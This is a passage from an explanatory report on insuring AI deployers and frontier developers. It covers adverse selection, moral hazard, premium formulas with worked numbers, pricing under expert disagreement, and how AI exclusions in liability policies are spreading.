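A retailer that demands proof of $10 million of cover will not accept an AI company's $2.3 million policy. A policy with a high deductible can still show a $10 million limit, but the retailer may doubt that a small company could pay the first $7.7 million itself. A better choice might be a cheaper policy that pays only for refunds a person has approved. A company with a working approval step would lose little cover under that condition, while one whose AI agent issues refunds without approval would lose nearly all its cover. The insurer would need reliable logs to enforce the condition.

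*Implementability in Insurance Markets with Adverse Selection* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that a menu of deductibles can get buyers to reveal how risky they are only if riskier buyers get deductibles no higher than those of safer buyers. Otherwise, a risky company would ask for the low deductible meant for safe ones. Giving the riskiest clients the highest deductibles makes sense when underwriters already know which clients those are.

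Competition can make the menu of policies unstable. In the example, if fewer than about 6% of applicants were risky, safe companies would prefer one shared policy at the average price to the small policy. An insurer could win every customer by offering that shared policy. A rival could then attract the safe companies with slightly less cover at a slightly lower rate, and the shared policy would lose money. Rothschild and Stiglitz concluded that no set of policies is stable in such a market. The instability comes from rivals undercutting one another. *Optimal Insurance Menu Design under the Expected-Value Premium Principle* (2026) notes that economists analyse a single seller separately. Affirmative AI cover still has few sellers, so a menu might last longer there than in car insurance.

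The menu also fails if customers can secretly buy more cover elsewhere. Stiglitz, Yun and Kosenko's *Revisiting Rothschild-Stiglitz* lets customers in the 1976 model hide some of their policies. Everyone then buys the same basic policy at an average price, and risky customers top it up to full cover. AI companies may already have such a top-up through silent coverage in their older cyber and errors-and-omissions policies. A risky company could choose the cheap, limited AI policy and rely on the old ones for the rest, so an underwriter should ask to see a client's other policies before inferring its risk from the one it chose.

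### How cover changes the buyer's care

A menu that sorts buyers well gives the riskiest company full cover, which removes its financial reason to become safer. Ge and Zhu (2023), in *AI Liability Insurance With an Example in AI-Powered E-diagnosis System*, show when a company will still take care. Their imaginary company sells software that diagnoses Covid-19, and it can reduce wrong diagnoses by paying for more training data. The insurer sees the losses but not the effort, so it cannot tell a careless company from an unlucky one. It pays a fixed share of each loss. The company makes the extra effort only if

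fall in error rate × total cost of errors × share of losses the company keeps ≥ extra cost of the effort.

With full cover the company keeps no share of the losses, so even a cheap and effective precaution doesn't pay.

Suppose a company can cut its expected annual losses from $3 million to $1 million by spending $400,000 a year on testing and human review. Without insurance, the company keeps the full $2 million reduction. If an insurer pays 80% of its losses, the company keeps only 20% of the reduction, or $400,000, which just covers the cost of the precautions. If the insurer pays 90%, the company keeps only $200,000, so it drops the precautions. An insurer that foresees this will charge the following premiums, again excluding the insurer's own costs.

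| Share of losses insured | Does the company take care? | Premium | Losses it keeps | Cost of care | Total yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | $0 | $1.0m | $0.4m | $1.4m |
| 80% | Yes | $0.8m | $0.2m | $0.4m | $1.4m |
| 90% | No | $2.7m | $0.3m | $0 | $3.0m |
| 100% | No | $3.0m | $0 | $0 | $3.0m |

Raising cover from 80% to 90% more than triples the premium. The company would promise to stay careful in return for full cover at $1 million, but the insurer cannot see whether it keeps the promise. The company could afford to pay quite a lot for monitoring that could show this.

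Different kinds of cost sharing encourage different kinds of care. A deductible gives the company a reason to prevent incidents, but once a loss exceeds the deductible, the company no longer saves money by containing it. Paying a percentage of each loss gives the company a reason both to prevent incidents and to contain losses. A limit leaves the largest losses with the company, but a company that would go bankrupt anyway has little reason to care how far a loss exceeds its assets. Trout reports other scholars' objection that a deductible is just less insurance. He partly accepts this but argues that even a small deductible can change behaviour out of proportion to its size.

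Cost sharing reduces only losses that the company can prevent. Ge and Zhu's model includes losses from the unpredictability of AI itself, which the company cannot reduce. These losses raise the premium without affecting the company's decision to take care. Making the company bear part of them reduces its protection without making anyone safer. A deployer's deductible also doesn't give the frontier developer a reason to train a better model.

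Cost sharing also cannot give a company a financial reason to prevent harm for which nobody will sue. Ge and Zhu's figures imply that a missed infection costs about $4,700, of which about $4,100 falls on people the patient infects. Few of those people could trace their illness to the software, so a real company would have little financial reason to prevent that harm, with or without insurance. Trout adds that a company can reduce its liability without reducing harm, for instance by destroying records of its negligence. A deductible gives the company a reason to do that as well as to test better.

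Monitoring can help with both hidden risk and hidden conduct. Trout cites an American study of drivers who let their insurers monitor them in return for a possible discount. Safer drivers were more likely to volunteer, and those who volunteered became 30% safer once monitoring began. AI agents already produce logs that insurers could use for similar monitoring. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* applied rules for reviewing or stopping risky actions to 1,000 real coding tasks. It estimated that the rules reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%, preventing losses that more accurate premiums would not have prevented.

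### What car insurance shows

If buyers know something about their own risk that insurers do not, people with more cover should have more accidents. *Testing for Asymmetric Information in Insurance Markets* (Chiappori and Salanié, 2000) looked for this pattern in French car insurance. It compared drivers who looked the same to the insurer, because the premium already reflects any difference the insurer can see. Using five statistical methods, it found no sign that, among people who had been driving for less than three years, those with more cover had more accidents.

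New drivers may not know how well they drive, while their insurers have records of many similar people. Cautious people may also buy more cover and drive more carefully, which would hide any tendency of reckless people to buy more cover.

Later studies gave mixed results. Chiappori, Jullien and colleagues (2006), in *Asymmetric information in insurance*, found that French drivers with more cover had more accidents. *Separating Moral Hazard from Adverse Selection in Automobile Insurance* followed French drivers from 1995 to 1997 and found evidence of moral hazard. French rules raise a driver's premium after a claim, which seemed to push high-risk drivers towards less cover over time. This could hide adverse selection in data from a single year. In Germany, Spindler, Winter and Hagmayer (2012) found that the link between cover and risk depended on the level of cover and the kind of risk. Cohen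 and Siegelman (2009), in *Testing for Adverse Selection in Insurance Markets*, reviewed the evidence and concluded that the link exists in some markets and groups of policies but not in others.

The French result of 2000 should only partly reassure AI insurers. The French insurers had plenty of data and their customers were beginners, whereas an AI insurer has few claims to study and some of its customers have tested their own products thousands of times.

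### Predictions for deployers

Adverse selection should appear among deployers and product makers, at least where they can choose whether to buy. There are many of them, they differ widely in their safeguards, and premiums based on revenue and sector don't reflect most of those differences. It should appear even if many companies misjudge their own controls. Rothschild and Stiglitz compare drivers who drink with drivers who don't. People who drink know that drinkers have more accidents on average, even if they don't know how drink affects them personally, and that knowledge is enough to affect how much insurance they buy. Likewise, a company knows whether a person approves its agent's refunds, even if it has never calculated an error rate.

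Moral hazard should appear too, mostly in small daily decisions such as raising the amount an agent may spend without approval. Insurers could look for both adverse selection and moral hazard in their own records.

| Prediction | Market data that would support it |
|---|---|
| Safer companies leave when prices rise | Companies that cancel had fewer incidents per task than similar companies that renew |
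| Riskier companies choose more cover | Among companies with the same size, sector and model, those with low deductibles have more claims |
| Insured companies become less careful | After the policy starts, staff review fewer of the agent's actions, or the agent gets wider powers |
| Monitoring attracts safer companies | Companies that agree to share logs had fewer incidents before the sharing began |

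More claims among companies with low deductibles could mean that riskier companies chose low deductibles or that low deductibles made companies less careful. Insurers could separate the two by comparing companies that bought cover because a customer required it with companies that bought it by choice. More claims among companies that bought by choice would suggest adverse selection. If companies that were required to buy became less careful afterwards, that would suggest moral hazard. The comparison would be imperfect because companies whose customers require cover may differ in other ways.

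An insurer would also need more than 400 policies in each group to have a good chance of telling a real difference from luck if 5% of one group and 10% of the other made a claim each year. A managing general agent with 200 policies in total could not do this alone, so insurers would have to pool their records.

### Predictions for frontier developers

There are too few frontier developers for an insurer to learn how much a typical one loses. Rothschild and Stiglitz assumed that insurers can spread risks over many customers, and they excluded dangers such as nuclear war and plague. With so few developers, however, an insurer can study each one separately, so it has less need to charge an average price.

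Adverse selection can occur even with a single buyer. Suppose an underwriter thinks that one developer's expected loss is equally likely to be $1 million, $3 million or $8 million, and the developer knows which. If the underwriter quotes the average of $4 million, the developer will accept only if the true figure is $8 million, so the underwriter should worry when a developer accepts quickly.

This changes if the developer misjudges its own risk. Trout argues that founders of AI companies tend to be overconfident, that overconfident people buy too little insurance, and that the company willing to build the most powerful agents fastest probably underestimates the danger most. Suppose a developer has an expected loss of $8 million but thinks it is $2 million. It will refuse a fair price because it will pay no more than $2.5 million. The riskiest buyer then leaves the market, the opposite of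 what Akerlof's model predicts. Better testing would not bring it back if the insurer believed the results but the developer did not.

Moral hazard is probably weak among developers at present. Trout notes that it grows with the amount of cover, and developers can buy little compared with what they might lose. A developer with a $50 million policy would still bear 95% of a $1 billion loss, so the race to release models before its rivals probably affects how careful it is much more than the policy does. Insurance is more likely to make a developer careless about smaller, more frequent claims, such as those for defamation.

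No statistical test will work on so few companies, but an underwriter can look for signs of hidden risk or conduct in each one. A developer might ask for a much higher limit shortly before it releases a new model, or cut its safety testing soon after the policy begins. The underwriter should also question a developer whose engineers say a serious failure is almost impossible but which objects to a large deductible, since by the engineers' estimate the deductible would cost it very little in expected losses.

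## Calculating a premium when loss records are short

Underwriters price a fire policy largely from the loss records of similar buildings. AI insurers have few loss records, and most of them describe companies unlike the one seeking cover. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study of 713 AI incidents and 249 lawsuits in which deployers barely appear. Deployers may have had few losses so far, or they may have settled quietly with their customers, and the two explanations would lead to very different premiums.

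### The formula and its inputs

Trout and colleagues propose a formula that uses tests and judgement to make up for missing records. (Trout's employer, AIUC, runs such tests and would gain if other insurers adopted the approach.) The formula is

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system factor × sector factor × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin).

Insurers calculate the expected loss from severity, probability and exposure. Severity is the average cost of an incident. Public databases of AI incidents rarely include costs, so insurers have to rely on their own claims files and on older kinds of claim. Red teaming can help them estimate the worst losses. If skilled attackers can't get an agent to release customer data, the underwriter can assume that very large losses of that kind are less likely.

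Probability is the number of incidents per unit of use. Until insurers have enough claims to calculate this rate, Trout and colleagues would estimate it by testing how often the client's system fails at realistic work. Unlike claims records, which reflect the average past system, these tests measure the client's current one.

Exposure is the amount of AI use. Insurers usually estimate it from revenue or company size, but a firm that occasionally summarises documents with AI may have the same revenue as one that runs thousands of AI customer service agents. Counting tasks or calls to the model would distinguish the two firms.

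The system factor adjusts the price for design features whose effect on losses is hard to measure, such as how well an agent separates its instructions from text written by strangers. Trout and colleagues note that nuclear insurers vary premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' reports, and that cyber insurers discount them by up to 25% for excellent security. The sector factor adjusts for where the agent is used, because the same agent can cause larger losses at a brokerage than in a retailer's stockroom. The accumulation loading covers the risk that one fault hits many clients. Trout and colleagues consider it the most uncertain part of the price, though they think the risk is low for now or manageable through exclusions.

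### A deployer's premium

Suppose a deployer's agents will complete 10 million tasks in a year. The underwriter expects 0.02 incidents per million tasks, at an average cost of $2 million each. The expected loss is

$2,000,000 × 0.02 × 10 = $400,000.

The agents have better safeguards than most (a factor of 0.8), but they work in finance (1.5) and run on a model that many other clients also use (1.3). With a profit margin of 10%, the premium is

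$400,000 × 0.8 × 1.5 × 1.3 ÷ 0.9 ≈ $693,000.

The least reliable number here is the 0.02, which means one incident in 50 million tasks. Testers would have to run about 150 million tasks without an incident to be confident that the rate was no higher. In practice the underwriter would have to multiply separate estimates, for instance one serious error in 100,000 tasks and one claim for every 500 serious errors. If both estimates are wrong by a factor of three in the same direction, the result is wrong by a factor of nine. A tenfold error would mean the right premium was either about $69,000 or about $6.9 million.

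A year without claims would leave the client's true incident rate uncertain. If the estimate is right, this client has an 82% chance of a year with no incidents. The chance is 98% if the true rate is a tenth of the estimate, and 14% if it is ten times the estimate. A year without incidents is therefore fair evidence against the highest rate but barely helps the insurer distinguish between the other two. An insurer with 50 similar clients would expect ten incidents a year and would soon notice if the actual number were one or a hundred.

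The average cost per incident can mislead too. Suppose 99 incidents in every 100 cost $1 million and the other costs $101 million. The average is $2 million, but an insurer that has seen only 20 claims has an 82% chance of having seen no large one, in which case it would estimate the average at $1 million. A policy limit reduces this problem.

Because the formula multiplies its inputs, moderate errors in the same direction compound. If the underwriter sets all six inputs 50% too high, the premium is more than 11 times what it should be.

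The adjustments can also count the same thing twice. Tests of the client's own agents already reflect their safeguards, so with a factor of 0.8 for good safeguards, the client may get credit for them twice. Without that factor, the premium would be $867,000. Similarly, if the $2 million came from claims in finance, the client may be charged twice for being a financial company once the sector factor is applied. Each factor should cover only what the other inputs leave out. For example, the system factor might reflect how quickly staff can stop an agent that misbehaves, which a test of the agent alone would miss.

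The formula has no separate term for commissions, claims handling and other expenses. If this insurer aimed to pay out 60% of its premiums in claims, the top of the usual range, it would divide by 0.6 instead of 0.9 and charge $1.04 million.

### When the client uses more AI than it expected

If the client triples its use of agents after signing, the right premium rises to about $2.1 million. The insurer has collected $693,000, less than the $1.2 million expected loss before any adjustments.

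An insurer can avoid this by charging for use. The original premium is about 7 cents per task, so the client could pay a deposit at the start of the year and settle the difference at the end. Workers' compensation insurers do something similar when they check a client's actual payroll. Trout and colleagues suggest getting usage figures from the company that supplies the model, which they compare to using devices that record how commercial vehicles are driven. They expect charging for use to make cover affordable for light users, who would no longer subsidise heavy ones. That would also weaken one cause of adverse selection.

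The choice of unit affects how the premium changes when a client switches models. A reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers, can use far more tokens than an older model on the same task. If the insurer charged per token, a client that switched to such a model would pay more, even if the new model made fewer mistakes. Charging per task would avoid this, but the insurer and the client would have to agree on what counts as one task.

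### Whether incidents are becoming rarer

A price per task also needs updating as AI changes. In AIUC's index, usage grew about 350% a year while incidents grew 100%, which at face value would justify cutting the price per task by more than half every year.

The data do not support such a precise discount. The incident index averages four series. One comes from the AI Incident Database, which relies on press coverage and voluntary submissions, and another counts lawsuits. The other two come from OpenAI and Anthropic disclosures, which include banned accounts and removed content. These two series partly count harms the companies prevented, and they rise when a company gets better at detection.

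The usage index combines the number of ChatGPT and Gemini users, messages sent, tokens processed and business spending on model access. Business spending counts twice, to offset the weight of consumer use in the other series. Most of the incidents also come from consumer use, but the failures an underwriter cares about happen inside businesses, which have good reason not to disclose them.

Trout and colleagues recalculated the ratio of incidents to use with one or two series left out at a time, and it fell in 44 of 45 versions. The decline is therefore fairly convincing, but its size is less certain. With one series left out, the 2025 ratio was anywhere from 11% to 31% of its 2023 level. The only comparison within a single company shows much less improvement. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold while ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell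 by only about an eighth, though better detection may be hiding a larger improvement.

Even the optimistic figure would not make a typical client cheaper to insure. Total incidents still rose, because usage grew faster than reliability improved. The index also does not measure cost, so it counts a lawsuit over a death the same as a lawsuit over a false statement.

### Combining a short record with expert judgement

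A client's own record is usually too short to price from but too relevant to ignore. Actuaries deal with this through credibility weighting, which blends the record with an estimate made beforehand. Hogarth and Kunreuther (1992), in *Pricing Insurance and Warranties*, explain that it is equivalent to using Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. A common version is

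estimate = *Z* × the client's own rate + (1 − *Z*) × the prior estimate, where *Z* = *n* ÷ (*n* + *k*).

Here *n* is the amount of experience in the client's record, and *k* is the amount of experience the underwriter thinks the prior estimate is worth.

Suppose the deployer has completed 25 million tasks with one incident, a rate of 0.04 per million. Experts had estimated 0.02, and the underwriter treats their opinion as worth 100 million tasks. The record then gets a weight of 25 ÷ 125 = 0.2, and the new estimate is

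0.2 × 0.04 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.024 incidents per million tasks.

The premium rises from $693,000 to $832,000. With no incidents, it would have fallen to $555,000. One incident therefore changes the premium by $277,000. That is a large difference for something that may have been bad luck, but it would have been far larger if the underwriter had relied on the record alone.

The premium depends heavily on *k*. If the underwriter gave the experts' opinion only as much weight as records of 25 million tasks, the premium after one incident would be $1.04 million. Car insurers can calculate a suitable *k* from how much the records of many drivers differ. AI insurers have too few clients to do this, and nobody has tracked how well AI experts predict insurance claims, so for now underwriters have to choose *k* by judgement.

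Old loss records may also describe a system that no longer exists. If the client changed its model 5 million tasks ago, a cautious underwriter might count only the tasks since then. The weight on the record would drop to about 5%, and the experts would determine nearly the whole price.

### A developer with no catastrophe on record

Credibility weighting helps much less with catastrophes. Suppose that frontier developers have operated for a combined 20 developer-years (one developer operating for one year is one developer-year) and none has caused a catastrophe. If the annual chance were about 14%, a clean record of that length would still happen 5% of the time:

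(1 − 0.139)²⁰ ≈ 0.05.

The record therefore cannot rule out an annual chance of about 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. For a $10 billion loss, a 14% chance means an expected loss of $1.4 billion a year, while a 0.1% chance means $10 million. The 14% figure is only the upper limit of what the record allows, but the record doesn't support choosing 0.1% either. To show that the chance was below 0.1%, insurers would need about 3,000 developer-years without such a loss, or 600 years with five developers.

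Two underwriters can weight this record correctly and still reach very different expected losses, only because they trusted different experts. One starts from an expert estimate of 0.1% and gives it the weight of 1,000 developer-years. The 20 clean years lower the expected loss from $10 million to $9.8 million. The other starts from an estimate of 5% and gives it the weight of 20 developer-years. The same record halves that estimate, which leaves an expected loss of $250 million.

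Both figures are also reliable only if the next year resembles past ones. Twenty years without a loss from weaker models would be poor evidence about a model that can do things no earlier model could. Neither figure includes the cost of keeping $10 billion available, which may exceed the expected loss.

### What insurers charge when experts disagree

Hogarth and Kunreuther tested how actuaries set prices when the odds are unclear, which economists call ambiguity. They sent a questionnaire to the 1,165 North American members of the Casualty Actuarial Society, and 469 replied. The actuaries had to price a one-year warranty on a computer part that cost $100 to repair. Some were told that experts agreed on the chance of failure. Others were told that experts disagreed, but that the actuary's own best estimate was that same number. The questionnaires also varied the chance of failure, the number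 of computers, and whether the computers would fail independently or all together.

With a 1% chance of failure, the expected cost is $1 per computer. Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros (1993), in *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure*, give median results for 100,000 computers that work out at these prices:

| | Experts agree | Experts disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Computers fail independently | $1.05 | $2.00 |
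| All computers fail together | $1.22 | $11.11 |

A price of $11.11 would be fair if the chance of failure were 11%, not 1%. Only 14 to 22 actuaries answered each version, so the figures are rough, but disagreement among experts raised the price at every probability. Five of the six actuaries who refused to insure at all had the version in which experts disagreed and all the computers would fail together. That version most resembles a defect in an AI model that many clients share.

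Standard economic theory predicts no difference between the two prices in the bottom row. If all the computers fail together, the insurer faces a single gamble with a 1% chance of losing, whether the experts all estimate 1% or their estimates average 1%. The actuaries' notes suggest that many worked out the expected loss and then raised it by an amount that felt safe. One wrote of wanting a "20% hedge". Of the 70 who recorded their reasoning, 30 raised the price without explaining how, and only five used a statistical measure of spread. The actuaries also added proportionally more when failure was less likely. The expected loss made up 72% of the price on average when the chance of failure was 10%, but 49% when it was 0.1%.

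Underwriters also asked for higher premiums when the chance or cost of a loss was uncertain. Kunreuther and colleagues received 171 questionnaires from 43 insurance companies. One scenario concerned an underground chemical tank with a 1% chance of a leak costing $1 million, an expected loss of $10,000. Underwriters asked for about $17,500 when both the chance and the cost were clear, $24,400 when the cost was uncertain, $27,000 when experts disagreed about the chance, and $32,300 when both were in doubt.

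A later experiment found a smaller effect. Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, asked 80 American insurance professionals to price cover for $100,000 of damage to a home from flood, hurricane or fire. Two advisers either agreed that the chance of damage was 1%, agreed that it was between 0.5% and 2%, or disagreed, with one estimating 0.5% and the other 2%. Compared with the agreed 1% estimate, average one-year premiums were 25% higher when the advisers agreed on the range and 30% higher when they disagreed.

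Some of that increase may occur because the midpoint of 0.5% and 2% is 1.25%, which justifies a 25% higher premium even if insurers don't dislike ambiguity. Cabantous and colleagues checked for this and still found an extra charge. But they calculated the expected loss at the midpoint as $1,125, when 1.25% of $100,000 is $1,250, so they corrected for too little of the increase. Even so, median premiums rose by 50 to 92.5%, more than the 25% the midpoint would justify. Insurers probably charge for ambiguity, but these experiments vary too much to give an AI underwriter a standard percentage.

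It can be sensible for insurers to charge extra when loss records are short. If three insurers put the chance of a loss at 1%, 2% and 4%, the first will quote the lowest price and win the client, quite possibly because it guessed too low. Each should therefore add a margin for that possibility. *Ambiguity and insurance*, a working paper from the London School of Economics, gives another reason. An insurer that wants to keep its risk of ruin low will often need more capital when estimates of that risk vary widely, and it has to earn a return on that capital.

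But the extra charges can compound. If the actuary, the underwriter and the reinsurer each add 30% for the same uncertainty, the price more than doubles. Kunreuther and colleagues recommend that actuaries and underwriters disclose their adjustments to each other. An AI insurer could do this by using its best estimate in each part of the formula and adding one separate charge for uncertainty.

Uncertainty can lead an insurer to refuse cover rather than raise the price. Only 9% of the reinsurance underwriters who received a similar survey gave usable answers, so Kunreuther and colleagues also interviewed some. When experts disagreed or a risk was unfamiliar, the reinsurers said they would probably cover it and might charge more. When they suspected that they were missing an important fact, or doubted the quality of the information, they tended to refuse at any price. These findings were preliminary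 and are decades old, but they suggest that an information gap is more likely than shared uncertainty to make insurance unobtainable. A developer that openly admits what it doesn't know may therefore get a better response than one that seems to be withholding information.

### What AI cover costs now

Public figures for AI premiums are scarce and vague. Agent Insured's *AI liability insurance market map 2026* (2026) gives a range of $15,000 to $45,000 a year for $5 million of cover, which it describes as a market observation, not a guarantee. This is weak evidence, but it allows a rough comparison. The range works out to $3,000 to $9,000 for each $1 million of cover. If 60% of the premium goes to claims, the insurer breaks even when about 1 in 560 clients loses the full $5 million each year at the lowest premium, or 1 in 185 at the highest.

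The refund company in the example paid $250,000 for $10 million of cover, or $25,000 per $1 million, which is roughly three to eight times the rate for real policies. The example's losses were invented, so the comparison does not show that real policies are underpriced. Insurers may expect fewer losses, or their exclusions may remove much of the risk.

Agent Insured puts premiums for limits of €15 million or more in the low to mid six figures for companies that use autonomous agents heavily in regulated sectors. It also reports that no standard rates exist and that actuaries are building their models from very few policies.

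Many insurers still don't use this kind of formula. According to an article in Insurance Thought Leadership, technology companies can buy an ordinary errors-and-omissions policy with an AI clause added, and the insurer sets the premium from revenue, headcount, sector and past claims, as it would for a payroll software company. The same article calls the total premium for dedicated AI liability cover "immaterial".

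Munich Re has avoided part of the problem since 2018 by selling policies that pay when a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level. Tests can measure accuracy directly, so the underwriter doesn't have to guess, as a liability underwriter does, how many wrong answers will lead to lawsuits.

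## Deciding what to exclude

Insurers wrote most business policies without AI in mind, so an underwriter renewing one has to decide how to treat AI losses. The underwriter can leave AI unmentioned, exclude the losses, cover them with a lower limit, or cover them explicitly and charge for that coverage.

Silence is the default, and it can cover a lot. The law firm Jones Day, in *“A-Eye” on Coverage*, explains that an accident with an autonomous vehicle may fit a general liability policy, a biased hiring tool may fit employment practices cover, and a failed logistics platform may fit a cyber or property policy. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 general liability policies, each with a 1-in-5,000 chance a year of an AI injury claim that costs $1 million. The expected loss is

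10,000 × (1 ÷ 5,000) × $1,000,000 = $2 million,

or $200 per policy. An underwriter could easily spend more than $200 of working time finding out how one customer uses AI. For small policies, a blanket exclusion may be cheaper than the knowledge needed to avoid one.

A sublimit is a reduced limit for one kind of loss. In the earlier example, 200 policies of $10 million each could cost insurers $2 billion if the model all the policyholders depend on failed. A $1 million sublimit for AI losses in each policy would cut that to $200 million and still pay for most ordinary mistakes. The trade outlet PYMNTS, in *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, cites a Financial Times report that insurers are moving to cap AI losses in cyber policies.

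Insurers have faced this choice before. After the NotPetya attack of 2017 led to claims under policies that didn't mention hacking, Lloyd's of London pressed its insurers to cover cyber losses explicitly or exclude them. CyberCube, which sells risk models to insurers, predicts that insurers will treat AI losses the same way, excluding them from policies where they don't belong and covering them in others, often with sublimits.

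### The standard forms and Berkley's exclusion

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, drafts the standard wording that most American liability insurers build on. Since January 2026 it has offered three optional endorsements (additions that change a policy's terms).

- CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from a general liability policy when the harm arises out of generative AI. (Personal and advertising injury includes defamation and invasion of privacy.)
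- CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from a separate policy for products and completed work.

All three define generative AI as any machine that has learned from data and can produce "content or responses", such as writing, pictures, sound, video or computer code (Insurance Services Office, *Exclusion*, 2025). A chatbot clearly fits, but it is less clear whether a factory camera that passes or rejects parts produces a "response". *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) uses such a camera to show how one bad setting could let through thousands of defective products, so a lot of money could depend on whether the camera's decisions count as responses.

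None of these forms affects claims for purely financial losses, because general liability policies seldom cover such claims. Those claims usually go to errors-and-omissions or directors' and officers' policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley wrote a much broader exclusion for these two kinds of policy and for fiduciary liability policies, which cover people who manage employee benefit plans.

Berkley's exclusion, which it calls "absolute", removes cover for claims based on or arising out of "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence". National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* reprints the full text. The exclusion applies whoever uses the AI, so a company that fails to spot a criminal's deepfake could lose cover even if it uses no AI itself. The clause also lists promises made by a chatbot, weak internal policies on AI, statements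 to investors about AI, and regulators' demands that the company look into AI risks.

Berkley's definition of AI covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce content, predictions, recommendations or decisions. It closely follows the definition in the European Union's AI Act but leaves out the Act's reference to autonomy (Hopkins, 2026, quotes both in *AI and Policy Wordings*). A spam filter or a credit-scoring model might qualify. An article in National Law Review points out that brokers, risk managers, claims handlers and judges will have to apply this definition, and that few of them can tell what happens inside an AI system. *The Hidden C-Suite Risk Of AI Failures* (2025), a commentary on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, asks whether even the insurer knows which systems fit.

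### What insurers cover, exclude and leave silent

Leung and colleagues' study of 55 AI threats and 26 insurance products shows how differently insurers treat the same threat. Three people coded each pairing of threat and product, and they counted a threat as covered if a product page named it. The researchers therefore call their figure of 53% affirmative coverage an upper bound. They found no position for about two-thirds of the 1,430 pairings, often because the product was unrelated to the threat.

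Eight products advertise cover for hallucinations, and nine for copyright and similar infringement. No product advertises cover for employees' use of AI tools that their company hasn't approved. None advertises cover for misleading investors about AI either, and liability policies have long excluded this when it is deliberate. No product covers the combined losses of many insurers' clients when one widely used model fails.

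Berkley's absolute exclusion removes 39 of the 55 threats from coverage, and a group of exclusions for architects and engineers removes 33. The count for the ISO forms is only three because Leung and colleagues included only threats that the wording directly names. They expect the forms to exclude far more in practice.

Some insurers sell cover for hallucinations while others exclude them, so an exclusion is poor evidence that a risk is uninsurable. Cover also doesn't match how often incidents are reported. In a companion paper, Leung and colleagues compared the same threats with 3,054 publicly reported incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products cover model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes, but no reported incident involved it. Deepfake fraud was the most frequent recent threat, but only three products cover it. Drift rarely makes the news, so these reports probably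 understate how often it happens. But insurers can also measure drift in advance, whereas deepfake losses depend on what criminals do and which employee they reach.

### How far the exclusions have spread

For most American policies, an exclusion reaches a customer only after an insurer files the form with state regulators, the regulators allow it, and an underwriter attaches it to the policy. Public figures cover filings well and approvals fairly well, but they are almost useless for showing which exclusions underwriters attach to actual policies.

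*The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, counted 4,078 state filing records for generative AI exclusions through July 31, 2026, compared with none in mid-2025. By then, 2,369 were in force. A later article, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026), repeats the 2,369 figure, but its headline refers to policies instead of filing records. If each record is one form in one state, an insurer that filed three forms in 50 jurisdictions would create 150 records, and about 27 such insurers would account for the total.

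Filings are concentrated. Seven insurers made over 60% of the generative AI filings between January and late April, according to data from the research firm Insuraviews. The Big "I", an association of independent insurance agents, summarises the data in *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*.

Insuraviews found that regulators had approved over 41% of these filings and rejected less than 1%. Many of the rest were presumably still pending. When regulators objected, they usually did so because the wording was too broad, the definition of AI was missing or inadequate, or the form conflicted with state AI laws. PYMNTS, citing The Information, reports that regulators approved more than 80% of requests from Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers. The samples differ, but both suggest that regulators seldom block these filings.

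Nobody has published a count of the policies that carry an exclusion. The Big "I" warns that insurers often file a form as a "back-pocket tool" and may attach it only to high-risk customers' policies, or never use it. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (July 2026) reports that Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Filings can also understate use, because surplus lines insurers, which take risks that the ordinary market declines, generally don't have to file their wording.

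The law firm Haynes Boone quotes an exclusion from an actual policy that removes cover for claims "in any way involving" the policyholder's use of generative AI. Hinton (2026) reports in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* that Erin Kenneally, whose company offers underwriters evidence for pricing AI risk, believes many companies have lost AI cover without knowing it. Her opinion is plausible, since few people reread a policy at renewal, but it is not a count of affected companies.

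### A false answer about a heater

Suppose a chain of hardware shops uses an AI agent, made by a small software company, to answer customers' questions. A customer asks whether a gas patio heater is safe to use in a closed garage. The manual forbids it, but the agent says yes. Carbon monoxide injures the customer, who sues the shops for $3 million, and the shops try to recover the money from the software company. A week earlier, the frontier developer had updated the model behind the agent, and the new version sometimes omits the word "not" when it summarises safety instructions.

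| Policy and wording | Likely outcome |
|---|---|
| Shops' general liability policy, silent on AI | The insurer pays, though it never charged for the risk |
| The same policy with CG 40 47 | The insurer can refuse, if the injury arose out of generative AI |
| The same policy with CG 40 48 | The insurer pays, because this form leaves bodily injury covered |
| Shops' separate products policy with CG 35 08 | The insurer can refuse, on the same test as CG 40 47 |
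| Shops' general liability policy with a $250,000 AI sublimit | The insurer pays $250,000 and the shops bear the rest |
| Software company's errors-and-omissions policy with Berkley's exclusion | The insurer can refuse, because the clause names statements by customer service agents |
| Software company's AI policy that excludes failures of the model supplier | The answer depends on what caused the error |

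Many errors-and-omissions policies already exclude bodily injury. If the agent had instead misdescribed a warranty and only cost the customer money, coverage would have depended mostly on the errors-and-omissions policy, and the ISO forms would have made little difference.

### Proving what caused the error

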